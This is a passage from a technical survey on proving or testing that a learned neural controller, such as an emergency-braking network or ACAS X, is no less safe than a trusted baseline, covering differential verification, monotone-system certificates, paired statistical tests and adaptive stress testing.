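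Many controllers pick the action with the highest score. The relevant property for them is Top-1 equivalence, which requires both networks to pick the same action. Differential reasoning does not help with this property, because even a small difference can change which score is highest. Teuber, Kern and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker property that requires agreement only where the old network's confidence is at least some threshold δ. But a driving network whose scores change gradually passes through low confidence when it switches from keeping speed to braking, so the weaker property does not cover the states that determine how late the car brakes.

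Related tools compare a neural network with a reduced or compressed version of itself. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) joins a large network and its reduced version into one bigger network to bound the difference between their outputs. *SimCert* (2026) certifies, with a stated probability, that a compressed network behaves like the original.

### Close outputs, different crashes

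All these tools are open-loop, and controllers with similar outputs can still produce different outcomes. In the earlier emergency-braking example, braking at 5.8 m/s² instead of 6 turned a stop into a crash. In general, if the baseline's braking doesn't depend on speed, an output error of ε changes the squared collision speed by up to 2εD. When the collision speed is near zero, a small change in its square is a large change in the speed.

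Comparing scores can be even more misleading. Suppose that, D metres from the wall, the baseline network gives braking a score of (34 − D)/100, the new network gives it (30 − D)/100, and both give keeping speed a score of 0. The two networks' scores never differ by more than 0.04. At 20 m/s, the baseline starts braking 34 m from the wall and stops in time, while the new network starts at 30 m and crashes at 6.3 m/s. Dividing every score by 1,000 would shrink the difference to 0.00004 without changing where either network brakes, so no bound ε on the score difference is small enough by itself to guarantee that the new network is as safe as the baseline.

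Two controllers can also have similar outcomes without similar outputs. With the break-even delay, the late-but-harder controller gives very different commands from the baseline but has the same collision speed.

VeryDiff also compares the two networks only on the same input, but after the first decision the two cars can have different speeds at the same position, so their networks receive different inputs. Its successors instead compare one network with itself on two inputs. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, extended VeryDiff's method to prove that similar inputs lead to the same classification. They formalised the core soundness results in the prover Isabelle and verified networks up to 500 ReLUs wide, where the previous best method had handled 15 ReLUs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for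 Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, prove that inputs within a given distance produce outputs within a given distance. When the bounds are too loose, they split the problem into cases by the sign of the difference between a neuron's values in the two runs. They tested the method on 817 problems, including aircraft collision avoidance, and consider this kind of verification much underexplored.

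The two kinds of result can be combined. If the new network's output is within ε of the old one's on every input, and the old one's output changes by at most δ between the two cars' states, then the two cars' commands differ by at most ε + δ. This bound holds only while the states stay close, and they may diverge in closed loop.

Asking only whether a_L ≤ a_B avoids this problem, because the acceleration comparison evaluates both networks in the same state. A differential verifier can prove this condition by proving an upper bound of zero on a_L − a_B. If it proves only that the outputs differ by at most ε, the developer can subtract ε from every command of the new network, so that it always brakes at least as hard as the old one. This correction reduces performance somewhat, is impossible where the old network already brakes as hard as the car can, and is also subject to the sampling problem.

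### Published proofs about neural closed loops

Several groups have proved that a neural closed loop keeps some property of a trusted baseline. The most common approach treats the network's error as a disturbance. If the baseline provably keeps the property under any disturbance up to Δ, and the network's command is always within Δ of the baseline's, then the network keeps the property too. In the car-and-wall example, a baseline that brakes at 6 m/s² and is designed to tolerate a loss of 0.2 m/s² must allow 34.5 m to stop from 20 m/s, instead of 33.3 m. Any network whose command is always within 0.2 m/s² of the baseline's then also stops in time.

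Schwan and colleagues use this approach for predictive controllers, which are reliable but slow because they solve an optimisation problem at every step. A network imitates the predictive controller, and a mixed-integer program finds the network's largest error. They also give a direct test for stability, which accepted more networks than an earlier method but took more computation. They demonstrate the framework on a power converter. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) extends the approach to nonlinear systems. If the error stays within the bound along the closed-loop motion, the network keeps the predictive controller's safety and stability guarantees. With random disturbances, the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

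These are proofs of inherited safety or stability, so they don't compare two crashes when the baseline itself fails.

Other results bound the distance between two motions. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) notes that a controller and its neural approximation produce trajectories whose difference has a bound proportional to the approximation error, if the closed loop's rate of change varies with the state at a rate of at most L. The textbook bound after t seconds is (σ/L)(e^(Lt) − 1) for an error σ. With σ = 0.1 and L = 1, the bound is 1.9 after 3 seconds and about 2,200 after 10 seconds, so it is useful only for short manoeuvres. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (2022) directly analyses the tracking error between a neural closed loop and an ideal reference model. Both start in the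 same state, which simplifies the analysis because the error starts at zero. The result limits how far the neural system can stray from the reference in either direction, but does not establish which is safer.

The aircraft system ACAS Xu would suit a real comparison. Its original controller looks up advice in tables that take over 2 GB, and 45 networks approximate those tables in about 3 MB. Clavière and colleagues analyse the closed loop with the networks, including sampling and delay, for encounters of up to 20 seconds. They check whether that loop can reach a collision but do not compare it with the loop that uses the tables.

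Apparently, no one has published a proof that a neural controller's collision speed is at most a baseline's from every starting state. Kolčák and colleagues included no neural controllers in their case studies, and in 2020 they listed combining their comparisons with refinement as future work. VerSAILLE uses refinement to handle networks. For emergency braking in a single lane, existing tools may already be enough for a first proof. KeYmaera X can prove an invariant like v² − 2Bd ≤ c, and N³V can check polynomial conditions on a network with three inputs.

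## What can be proved when the equations of the plant are unknown?

Without exact equations for a car's brakes, tyres and road, a proof has to start from a weaker assumption. One option is a model learned from data, with a limit on its error, which supports claims about where the car will be. Another is a qualitative fact about the plant, for example that pressing the brake harder never makes the car slow down less. We can infer much less about any one car from such a fact, but it can be enough to rank two controllers.

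### How a model's error grows

Let the real system obey x′ = f(x), where f is unknown, and let a trained network N predict the motion by z′ = N(z). Both start in the same state. Suppose that N's error, |f(x) − N(x)|, is at most σ in every state, and that N has Lipschitz constant L, which means that |N(x) − N(z)| is at most L|x − z|. The gap Δ = x − z then changes at the rate

Δ′ = (f(x) − N(x)) + (N(x) − N(z)).

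The first bracket is at most σ in size and the second at most L|Δ|, so the gap grows no faster than a quantity that obeys y′ = σ + Ly and starts at zero. Solving that equation gives the bound quoted earlier for neural approximations of controllers:

|Δ(t)| ≤ (σ/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

With σ = 0.1 and L = 1, the bound on the prediction error after 3 seconds is 0.1·(e³ − 1) ≈ 1.9 m/s. Suppose the model predicts that the learned controller's car will then be 2 m/s slower than the baseline's. Each of the two predicted speeds may be off by up to 1.9 m/s, so the learned controller's car could actually be faster.

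Knowing more about the plant makes the bound much tighter. If a car follows fixed commands and only its predicted acceleration is wrong, by up to 0.1 m/s², its speed is off by at most 0.3 m/s after 3 seconds and its position by at most 0.45 m. The general formula, with L = 1, gives 1.9 for the same car because it allows for errors in speed and position to increase each other.

Errors can stay bounded if the system damps them. Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems*, prove a version for systems that move in steps. If disturbances can separate two runs from the same state by up to q in one step, and each step multiplies an existing gap by at most L, the gap after t steps is at most q(1 + L + … + L^(t−1)). With q = 0.1, this bound reaches 16.4 after 30 steps if L = 1.1, but never exceeds 1 if L = 0.9.

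### Where the error limit comes from

If the error of a neural network model of the plant is bounded, it can be treated as a disturbance. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) proves that if the network is within σ of the true dynamics at every state in a region, then every real motion in that region is also a motion of the network model with an added disturbance of size at most σ. The disturbance at each moment is the real rate of change minus the network's prediction. A safety proof that covers all such disturbances therefore also holds for the real system in that region.

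When the plant's equations are unknown, it is hard to prove a bound on the error of a network that models the plant. Abate and colleagues prove such a bound by alternating between training the network and running an exact solver that searches for a state where the error is too large. The solver needs the true equations, which are available in their work because the method is meant to replace complicated known equations with a network that is easier to analyse.

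For an unknown plant, engineers can measure the error only at finitely many states. To cover the states in between, they have to assume that the error changes by at most M per unit of distance. If the error is at most σ₀ at every point of a grid with spacing h, it is at most σ₀ + Mh/2 everywhere. With 20 grid values per variable, a plant with two state variables needs 400 measurements, and one with six needs 64 million. The assumption fails on a road with patches of ice, because grip jumps at the edge of the ice.

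### Reachable sets for learned models

Given a learned model, a verifier can compute which states the closed loop may reach. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents a tool that does this when the controller, the plant model or both are neural networks. The tool describes a set of states by a simple polynomial plus an interval that covers all approximation errors. At each decision, it bounds the network's possible commands by linear functions of the state, then moves the set forward through the dynamics. The linear functions preserve relationships between variables, such as faster cars being further along, which would be lost if the tool kept only a separate range for each variable.

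Shen and Chou compared the computed sets with the spread of 100,000 sampled runs:

| System | State variables | Horizon | Computed width relative to sampled width | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six coupled quadrotors | 72 | 2 s | 1.37 on average, for positions | 0.20 s |
| Ten-joint robot arm | 40 | 1 s | 1.75 and 1.96, at the tip | 0.05 s |
| The same arm, starting set split into 512 parts | 40 | 1 s | 1.53 and 1.44, at the tip | 0.39 s |

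The reachable sets can be computed fast enough to use during training and planning. Shen and Chou penalised large sets during training, which made the sets much tighter but slightly reduced accuracy. A real robot arm pushing a T-shaped block used the sets to replan about ten times a second.

Long horizons remain difficult. For one quadrotor under a neural controller, the computed volume was typically 1.9 times the sampled volume at the standard horizon and 18.6 times at a horizon five times as long. The calculation also failed in 42% of runs. Splitting the starting set reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the failure rate to 24%. Contact between objects also remains difficult to handle.

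More fundamentally, the guarantees hold "with respect to the learned dynamics", as Shen and Chou put it. They suggest adding an error limit estimated from data, but that limit holds only with a stated probability. Two other recent verifiers also take the dynamics as given: *Closing the Loop* and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), which combines forward analysis with a backward search.

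### Comparing controllers on a road with unknown grip

Now suppose that nobody knows how slippery the road is. When a controller commands a deceleration u, the car gets μ·u, where μ ≥ 0 is an unknown friction factor that may vary along the road. Let w = v²/2 again be the kinetic energy per kilogram. The car loses μ·u of it per metre, so after the same distance x from the same start,

w_L(x) − w_B(x) = −∫ μ·(u_L − u_B) dx, taken from 0 to x.

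If the learned controller brakes at least as hard as the baseline at every position, the right-hand side cannot be positive, whatever μ is. The learned controller's car is therefore never the faster of the two at the same position. In the table, both cars start at 20 m/s, 30 m from the wall, and brake immediately, and μ is the same along the whole road:

| Friction factor | Collision speed, baseline at 6 m/s² | Collision speed, learned controller at 8 m/s² |
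|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 m/s | 0 |
| 0.5 | 14.8 m/s | 12.6 m/s |
| 0.2 | 18.1 m/s | 17.4 m/s |
| 0 | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |

We can't prove an absolute limit below 20 m/s for either car, because no such limit holds on every road. The comparison between the cars still holds in every row, because both cars drive on the same road.

The acceleration can be any unknown function F(x, v, u) of position, speed and braking command, including the effects of slopes, drag and worn brakes, and friction need not enter as a factor. The only assumption is that a larger u never gives a larger acceleration. If the learned controller's command u_L is at least the baseline's command u_B in every state, its acceleration is never higher than the baseline's in the same state. The acceleration comparison for neural controllers then applies, with the same technical condition and the same problem with sampling. A network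 verifier can check u_L ≥ u_B without a model of the plant.

### Late braking on a patchy road

The comparison breaks down for the controller that brakes at 8 m/s² after 0.25 s, which does better than the baseline from this start on a dry road. Now let the friction factor drop to 0.2 over the last 15 m:

| Stretch of road | Baseline's command | Learned controller's command | Friction factor | Extra energy the learned controller removes |
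|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 m | 6 | 0 | 1 | −30 |
| Next 10 m | 6 | 8 | 1 | +20 |
| Last 15 m | 6 | 8 | 0.2 | +6 |

The total is −4, so the learned controller's squared speed at the wall is higher by 8. The baseline hits the wall at √184 = 13.6 m/s and the learned controller at √192 = 13.9 m/s. The learned controller hits faster because it leaves more of its braking for the bad road. The two speeds would be equal if the factor on the last stretch were one third.

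Uniformly poor grip would not have caused this, because with the same μ everywhere the total is −30μ + 50μ = 20μ, which is never negative. From this start, the late controller is therefore no worse whatever the value of μ. If μ can vary along the road, the worst case is the highest μ on the first 5 m and the lowest afterwards. The late controller is then no worse as long as 50 times the lowest μ is at least 30 times the highest, so the lowest must be at least 60% of the highest. A developer could defend that assumption on a dry motorway, but could hardly defend it in winter.

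### When braking harder reduces grip

The assumption that a larger command never gives a larger acceleration is false for a car whose wheels can lock. A braked tyre turns slightly more slowly than it would if it rolled freely, and this difference is called slip. Grip rises with slip up to a peak and, on most paved surfaces, then falls, so a driver who presses the pedal past the peak gets less braking, and a locked wheel usually grips less than one that still turns.

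Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from a wall, on a wet road that allows a deceleration of up to 7 m/s² while the wheels turn but only 5 m/s² once they lock. The baseline commands 6 m/s², achieves it, and hits the wall at 6.3 m/s. The learned controller commands 8 m/s², which locks the wheels, and hits the wall at √(400 − 2·5·30) = 10 m/s, even though it commands harder braking than the baseline in every state and passes the network check.

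Anti-lock brakes release the pressure when a wheel is about to lock. Ideally, the car then brakes as hard as commanded or as hard as the available grip allows, whichever is less. A stronger command therefore never reduces braking, so the comparison holds again, and the learned controller's car stops after 28.6 m. The controller's certificate now depends on the anti-lock system, and the developer has to establish separately that a stronger command never produces weaker braking with that system.

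### Systems that preserve order

Plants in which more input never leads to less output belong to a well-studied class. A system that moves in steps by x⁺ = f(x, u) is monotone if x ≤ y and u ≤ v together imply f(x, u) ≤ f(y, v), where one state is at most another if each of its variables is. For a car that holds acceleration a for T seconds, the step is

x⁺ = x + vT + aT²/2, v⁺ = v + aT.

Both right-hand sides rise with position, speed and acceleration, so the car is monotone. If one car starts further along and faster than another, and accelerates at least as much, it stays further along and at least as fast.

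This yields another comparison for unknown plants. If the learned controller's acceleration command is never higher than the baseline's at the same step, then by induction its car is never ahead of the baseline's car or moving faster than it at any step, so it reaches the wall no earlier. If its speed also never rises while it brakes, it hits the wall no faster, because it cannot speed up during any extra travel time. The argument covers sampling because a step can be one decision period.

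However, the commands have to be ordered at equal times, even though the two cars are then in different states. This is easy to ensure if the baseline brakes at a constant rate, because any controller that always brakes at least as hard satisfies the condition. It is harder if the baseline coasts until it is 30 m from the wall, which is why gentle early braking led to a worse crash in the earlier sampling example.

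### Certifying an unknown monotone system

Monotonicity can also prove absolute safety for a plant whose equations nobody has. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, assume that:

- the system is monotone;
- a simulator can compute the next state from any chosen state and input;
- the unsafe set is upper closed, which means that every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe.

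"Past the wall" is such a set, and so is "some road segment is too crowded".

The value of a barrier certificate B may rise as the system runs, as long as it never crosses a threshold δ that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. A monotone system is safe exactly when it has a barrier certificate that is itself monotone. To show that a safe system has one, take all the states the system can reach and add every state below one of them. A step cannot leave this larger set, because a state below a reachable one moves to a state below another reachable one. Any state above an unsafe state is also unsafe, so if the set contained an unsafe state, the system could reach one too. A function that takes one low value on this set and one high value elsewhere is therefore a monotone certificate.

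Monotonicity then reduces a check of infinitely many states to a check of box corners. Suppose the state space is divided into boxes, and x is any state in a box with lower corner p and upper corner r. If B(x) ≤ δ, then B(p) ≤ δ. The state that follows x is at most the state that follows r under the highest input. So it is enough to verify, for each box, that if B(p) ≤ δ, then B is at most δ one step after r under that input.

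Coarse boxes make this test too strict, because p and r may be far apart. A more general certificate requires B to stay below δ only after it has been below δ for K steps in a row. In a traffic example with two road segments, four boxes were enough with K = 100, but K = 1 took 103,000.

The search for B works as follows:

1. A network whose design guarantees that it is monotone proposes B.
2. Training reduces a loss that adds up all violations at the corners. If the loss reaches exactly zero, the network is a valid certificate and the search ends.
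3. Otherwise the algorithm increases K and trains again, up to a limit.
4. If that fails too, it refines the boxes and repeats. When its budget runs out it returns "fail", which proves nothing either way.

The same procedure can train a controller together with B. The experiments treated each system as a black box:

| System | Variables | K | Simulator samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 100 | 2 | 107 | 10 s |
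| Population model | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 s |
| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 9 min |
| Oscillators connected like a power grid | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 13 min |
| Ribosomes moving along a strand of RNA | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 h |

In every row, the number of samples equals the number of variables plus 3K + 1, so it grows linearly instead of exponentially. On the population model, a method based on Lipschitz constants needed a million samples for two variables and ran out of memory at 50. A method that learns from counterexamples did not converge within 12 hours for three or more variables.

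The guarantee applies only to the simulator, so it may not hold for a car that the simulator models incorrectly. Monotonicity also has to be justified from knowledge of the physics, because no finite number of queries can confirm it, although two queries with results in the wrong order are enough to refute it.

Galarza-Jimenez and colleagues build certificates from recorded runs when no simulator is available. Their method relies on the plant being monotone. If one car stopped in time, a car with the same dynamics and inputs that started no further along and no faster would also have stopped in time. When disturbances are unknown, the method also needs Lipschitz constants to allow for differences between runs.

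### A sensible braking controller breaks the order

These results fit the car with constant braking much better than the car with a realistic controller. Suppose two cars are moving at 20 m/s, one 29 m from a wall and the other 31 m. The controllers update the braking once a second, and brake at 6 m/s² if the wall is within 30 m. After a second, the car that started nearer is 12 m away at 14 m/s, while the other is 11 m away and still moving at 20 m/s. The car that started farther away is now both closer and faster, so the closed loop is not monotone even though the plant is. This happens because the controller brakes harder when the wall is closer.

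Alavi and colleagues require the controllers they train to be monotone as well. For a car, this means acceleration may never fall as the car nears the wall, so the controller can brake fully the whole time but cannot wait and then brake.

Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, use a different order that can tolerate some of this. They assume that a car is at least as likely to avoid an obstacle when it is further away or slower, but not that its motion preserves order. Their car uses a neural network to detect the obstacle and then chooses no braking, light braking or full braking. They group the car's states into boxes, each of which can lead to several others. When one possible next box is worse than another, the assumption lets them delete the better one. This made probabilistic verification about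 ten times faster, and if the assumption is true, the result never overstates safety.

They also show that the assumption can be false. In one example, detection improves as the car approaches, and a car at 11 m/s is more likely to stop from 13 m (31.5%) than from 14 m (29.6%). In another, a car 20 m away is safer at 9 m/s (50%) than at 8 m/s (34%), because the faster car reaches the range for hard braking a second sooner.

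To measure the error this introduces, Cleaveland and colleagues checked every way of resolving the choices in a small model of the car. The assumption held in all cases for 15 of the 17 pairs of states they had used, and in 50% and 66% of cases for the other two. The simplified model gave a minimum safety probability of 0.990, but the true minimum was 0.986, so it put the maximum risk of a crash at 1.0% instead of 1.4%. For a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry, the simplified model gave a minimum of 0.303, and the true minimum was 0.261. In larger models of the car, the simplified estimates stayed below the safety rate observed in simulation, so the shortcut is useful for finding weak designs quickly, but a certificate needs the assumption to hold for every pair of states it uses.

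### When no direction is safer

Some systems, such as a car with traffic behind it, have no simple order. Suppose the car and its follower both drive at 20 m/s with a gap of 24 m, and the driver behind reacts after 1 s and brakes at 6 m/s². If the front car also brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by 20 m and both cars stop safely. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², its stopping distance is 8.3 m shorter and the car behind hits it at 7.2 m/s. Being further back makes the front car safer from the wall but increases the danger from the follower, so the unsafe set is not upper closed. A controller that always brakes harder than the baseline can therefore cause a crash that the baseline would have avoided.

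Increasing the steering angle does not have a consistent effect on progress or safety. Turning either left or right from straight ahead reduces forward progress. An obstacle in the lane has safe positions on both sides, so moving right can take the car from safe to unsafe and back to safe.

A system that is not monotone as a whole can sometimes be split into monotone parts. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*, learn a certificate for each part from corner samples and then check a condition on how the parts are connected. The connections must be known. They show that such a split exists whenever each variable's effect on each other variable has a fixed sign. A controller that always brakes harder nearer the wall can meet this fixed-sign condition, because a position nearer the wall then always lowers the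 next speed. Steering still does not meet it, because the effect of heading on forward progress changes sign as the heading passes through straight ahead.

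## What can test runs of both controllers establish?

A developer without an envelope, equations or a monotone plant can still run both controllers and compare the results. Test runs can show, with a stated confidence, that the learned controller does no worse on average, or in nearly all scenarios of a given kind. However many runs there are, they can't prove that it does no worse from every state, although a single run in which it does worse than the baseline from the same state would disprove this.

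### Running both controllers on the same scenarios

In a paired test, each scenario fixes the starting state, the road and all random inputs, such as sensor noise. The tester runs the scenario once with each controller and records the difference in collision speed, y = J_L − J_B, which is negative when the learned controller does better.

Pairing removes most of the variation that has nothing to do with the controllers. The variance of the difference is

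Var(y) = Var(J_L) + Var(J_B) − 2·Cov(J_L, J_B).

Suppose each controller's collision speed has a standard deviation of 5 m/s, mainly because some obstacles appear closer than others. If the tester uses different scenarios for the two controllers, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference in collision speed is 25 + 25 = 50. If both controllers face the same scenarios and their collision speeds have a correlation of 0.98, twice the covariance is 49 and the variance of the difference is 25 + 25 − 49 = 1. Using the same scenarios therefore requires a fiftieth as many runs for the same precision.

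Simulators generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so two runs with the same seed begin with the same random inputs. The inputs can differ later. For example, if one car meets an extra driver whose behaviour requires a random number, every later number in that run shifts by one place. Giving each driver and each sensor its own seed prevents this. Other drivers can still act differently in the two runs, because a shared seed fixes only the rule by which they react.

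If the only outcome is crash or no crash, the results fit in a small table. Here is an invented example with 10,000 scenarios:

| | Baseline crashes | Baseline avoids a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller crashes | 60 | 8 |
| Learned controller avoids a crash | 20 | 9,912 |

The learned controller crashes 68 times and the baseline 80 times. Only the 28 scenarios in which exactly one controller crashes help show which is better. The learned controller crashes in eight of these and the baseline in 20. If each were equally likely to be the one that crashes, the learned controller would crash in eight or fewer only 1.8% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But any one of those eight crashes disproves the state-by-state claim in the simulator.

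### A margin fixed in advance

Finding no significant difference between two controllers does not show that they are equally safe, because the test may have been too small. Suppose 25 paired runs give a mean difference of 0.3 m/s in the baseline's favour, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. This difference is not significant in an ordinary test, yet the data are compatible with a learned controller that is 0.64 m/s worse.

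A non-inferiority test, a method familiar from drug trials, puts the burden of proof on the new controller. Before the test, someone chooses a margin M, the largest average worsening that would be acceptable. With n runs, mean difference ȳ and standard deviation SD, the learned controller passes at 95% confidence if

ȳ + 1.645·SD/√n < M.

For 400 runs with ȳ = 0.05 m/s and SD = 1 m/s, the left side is 0.13 m/s, so the controller passes with a margin of 0.2 m/s and fails with a margin of 0.1 m/s. If the two controllers are equally good, a 90% chance of passing requires about 215 runs for a margin of 0.2 m/s and about 860 for 0.1 m/s. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs required. With a margin of zero, passing requires evidence that the learned controller is better, so one exactly as good as the baseline passes only one time in twenty.

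Developers usually test several candidates, which also raises the chance that one passes by luck. If ten candidates that should all fail each take an independent test at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for one-off choices such as whether to treat a patient. Its method learns several policies from one part of the data, each with a different incentive to abstain when unsure, and replaces every abstention with the baseline's choice. It then tests the policies one by one on the rest of the data, dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates, and returns the first that is provably better than the baseline. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the rate of false passes stayed at or below the intended 5%. A simpler method did better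 with 500 samples or fewer, but with 1,000 or more, this one found improvements most often. The method uses a margin of zero. A driving controller would need a different way of estimating outcomes, because its decisions affect later states.

### When no run fails

The formula for the margin fails when crashes are very rare. If neither controller crashes in any run, every difference is zero, so the standard deviation is also zero, and the formula leads to the unjustified conclusion that the learned controller is not even slightly worse than the baseline.

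An exact calculation avoids this. If the learned controller crashes with probability p, the chance of n independent runs without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Any p for which this chance is below 5% is implausible, so with 95% confidence

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05 = 2.996. For 1,000 runs the bound is 0.3%. The highway network that later failed verification had completed 1,000 crash-free runs in normal traffic, which established only that bound. A single crash in 1,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.47%. If no car in the test goes faster than 20 m/s, a crash rate of at most 0.3% limits the mean collision speed over all runs to 0.06 m/s. The learned controller then passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.06 m/s, even against a baseline that never crashes.

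The runs have to be independent draws from the scenarios of interest. Running ten scenarios 100 times each with different sensor noise doesn't give 1,000 independent draws.

For very safe systems, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review of how such systems reach regulatory approval, puts the current rate of mid-air collisions for jet transport at about one in 650 million flight hours. A new system would have to fly about two billion hours without a collision to show that it achieves this rate. That is 26 years of all the world's jet traffic at the present 75 million hours a year.

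### Claims about pairs of runs

The same calculation applies to any yes-or-no property of a pair of runs, such as "the learned controller hits the wall no faster than the baseline". If this is true in all of 459 random paired runs, then with 99% confidence it is true in at least 99% of scenarios, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. The largest difference y in those runs is, with 99% confidence, an upper bound on the 99th percentile of the difference. This is a weaker form of the state-by-state claim, because it leaves out up to 1% of scenarios and doesn't limit how bad they are.

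Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems*, developed a general method for such claims, which they treat as hyperproperties, or properties of several runs together. Their logic can express, for example, the claim that, with probability at least 0.95, two runs of an engine with slightly different parameters reach the desired working region at nearly the same time. The method works on a black-box system as long as one can draw sample runs from it.

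Wang and colleagues' algorithm draws samples in batches until it can decide whether the claim holds. After each batch, it computes a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the probability and stops if the risk of a wrong answer is low enough. This type of interval keeps its error rate within the stated limit whatever the true probability is. Earlier sequential methods required testers to know in advance how far the true probability was from the claim's threshold, which they rarely do. The algorithm produced bounds at 99% confidence from a few hundred samples for a Toyota powertrain model and a large queueing network, both too complex for exhaustive analysis.

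The logic can also nest one probability inside another. A manufacturer whose cars vary in their brakes and tyres could use it to claim that, for at least 95% of those cars, the learned controller's crash probability is no higher than the baseline's.

### Searching for encounters that the new system loses

Random tests rarely find the cases in which a good new system does worse than a good old one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore searched for those cases, comparing a new system, ACAS X, with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as the baseline. TCAS, which large aircraft have carried since the 1990s, projects both aircraft forwards in straight lines and applies hand-written rules. ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that an optimiser computed from a probabilistic model. TCAS is an accepted baseline more than a verified one,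 and comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers also use an unverified baseline.

The method runs two copies of a flight simulator side by side. Both aircraft carry ACAS X in one copy and TCAS in the other. Both copies receive the same seed at every step, and the search chooses the seeds. The US Federal Aviation Administration had supplied the two systems as compiled programs whose internal state is hidden, but the same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search can return to any moment by replaying them. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats these steps:

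1. Follow the tree of seeds tried so far, choosing at each step the seed with the best average reward plus a bonus for seeds that the search has rarely tried.
2. Add a new seed from time to time, more often at points the search has visited a lot.
3. From the new seed on, finish the encounter with random seeds.
4. Compute the total reward, update the averages along the path, and remember the best path found.

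The reward has three parts. When the ACAS X simulation ends, the first part adds a fixed bonus for a near mid-air collision, or otherwise subtracts the closest distance between the aircraft. The second part reverses the signs for the TCAS simulation, so a near collision subtracts the bonus and a miss adds the closest distance. The third part adds, at each step, the logarithms of the probability densities of what happened in the two simulators. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so this part favors the most likely encounters among those where only ACAS X has a near collision.

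Lee and colleagues drew 2,700 starting situations from a model fitted to radar data on US air traffic. They simulated each start 3,000 times, for up to 50 one-second steps, and kept the ten best paths. They then swapped the two systems' roles and repeated the experiment.

| Goal of the search | Paths kept | Paths with a near collision | Starts they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails and TCAS does not | 27,000 | 28 | 10 |
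| TCAS fails and ACAS X does not | 27,000 | 39 | 22 |

In one of the encounters where ACAS X did worse than TCAS, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both to level off, but they had crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond. It then strengthened the advice in the same direction, which brought them back together. With TCAS, which gave no advice, the aircraft passed safely. In two other cases, TCAS succeeded because it alerted earlier. ACAS X is designed to alert late to avoid unnecessary alarms, which leaves little time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or turning fast.

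TCAS lost for different reasons. In one encounter, it told the aircraft to cross in altitude and reversed the advice just before they did. In a head-on encounter, it gave its first advice just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, then reversed it. Because the pilots responded to each instruction after a delay, the aircraft crossed twice more and nearly collided at the third crossing.

Lee and colleagues judged all the encounters that ACAS X lost to be operationally rare. They found it reassuring that the search turned up more failures for TCAS, in line with earlier studies based on random sampling. However, the counts of 28 and 39 don't measure risk, because the search targets failures and several paths come from the same start. A failure may also exist from a start where the search found none. Finally, once the aircraft behave differently in the two simulations, the shared seed can produce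 different pilot commands, so some of the losses may be partly due to different inputs.

The search is still far better than random testing at finding failures. In a separate trial with ACAS X alone, the tree search found more near collisions the longer it ran, and random sampling found none in the same computing time.

### Safer overall, worse in some encounters

Large simulation studies at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which Lee and colleagues summarise, compared TCAS with the same version of ACAS X:

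| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near collisions per million encounters, radar-based set | 218 | 174 | 20% |
| Near collisions per million encounters, second set | 436 | 363 | 17% |
| Near collisions per million encounters, third set | 41,060 | 18,730 | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft, in 293,101 encounters | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Reversed advisories in the same encounters | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

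These totals don't determine how many encounters ACAS X makes worse. In the radar-based set, ACAS X has 44 fewer near collisions per million encounters than TCAS. Let *a* be the number of ACAS X near collisions per million encounters that TCAS would have avoided. TCAS must then have *a* + 44 that ACAS X would have avoided. The totals allow any *a* from 0, where ACAS X never makes an encounter worse, to 174, where TCAS would have avoided all of ACAS X's near collisions. The search showed that *a* is not zero, but only paired runs on a representative sample could estimate it.

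### What regulators accepted

RTCA, the US standards body for avionics, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. Developers already knew that a prototype did worse than TCAS in some encounters. As Katz and colleagues describe it, the approval process did not require ACAS X to match TCAS in every encounter.

The main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Comparing two systems' risk ratios compares their safety on average, which is one of the four readings of "no less safe". Evaluators also count unnecessary alerts, reversals and altitude crossings, because pilots who receive many false alarms may stop trusting the system. Designers could reduce some of the remaining collision risk by alerting earlier, but this would cause more alarms.

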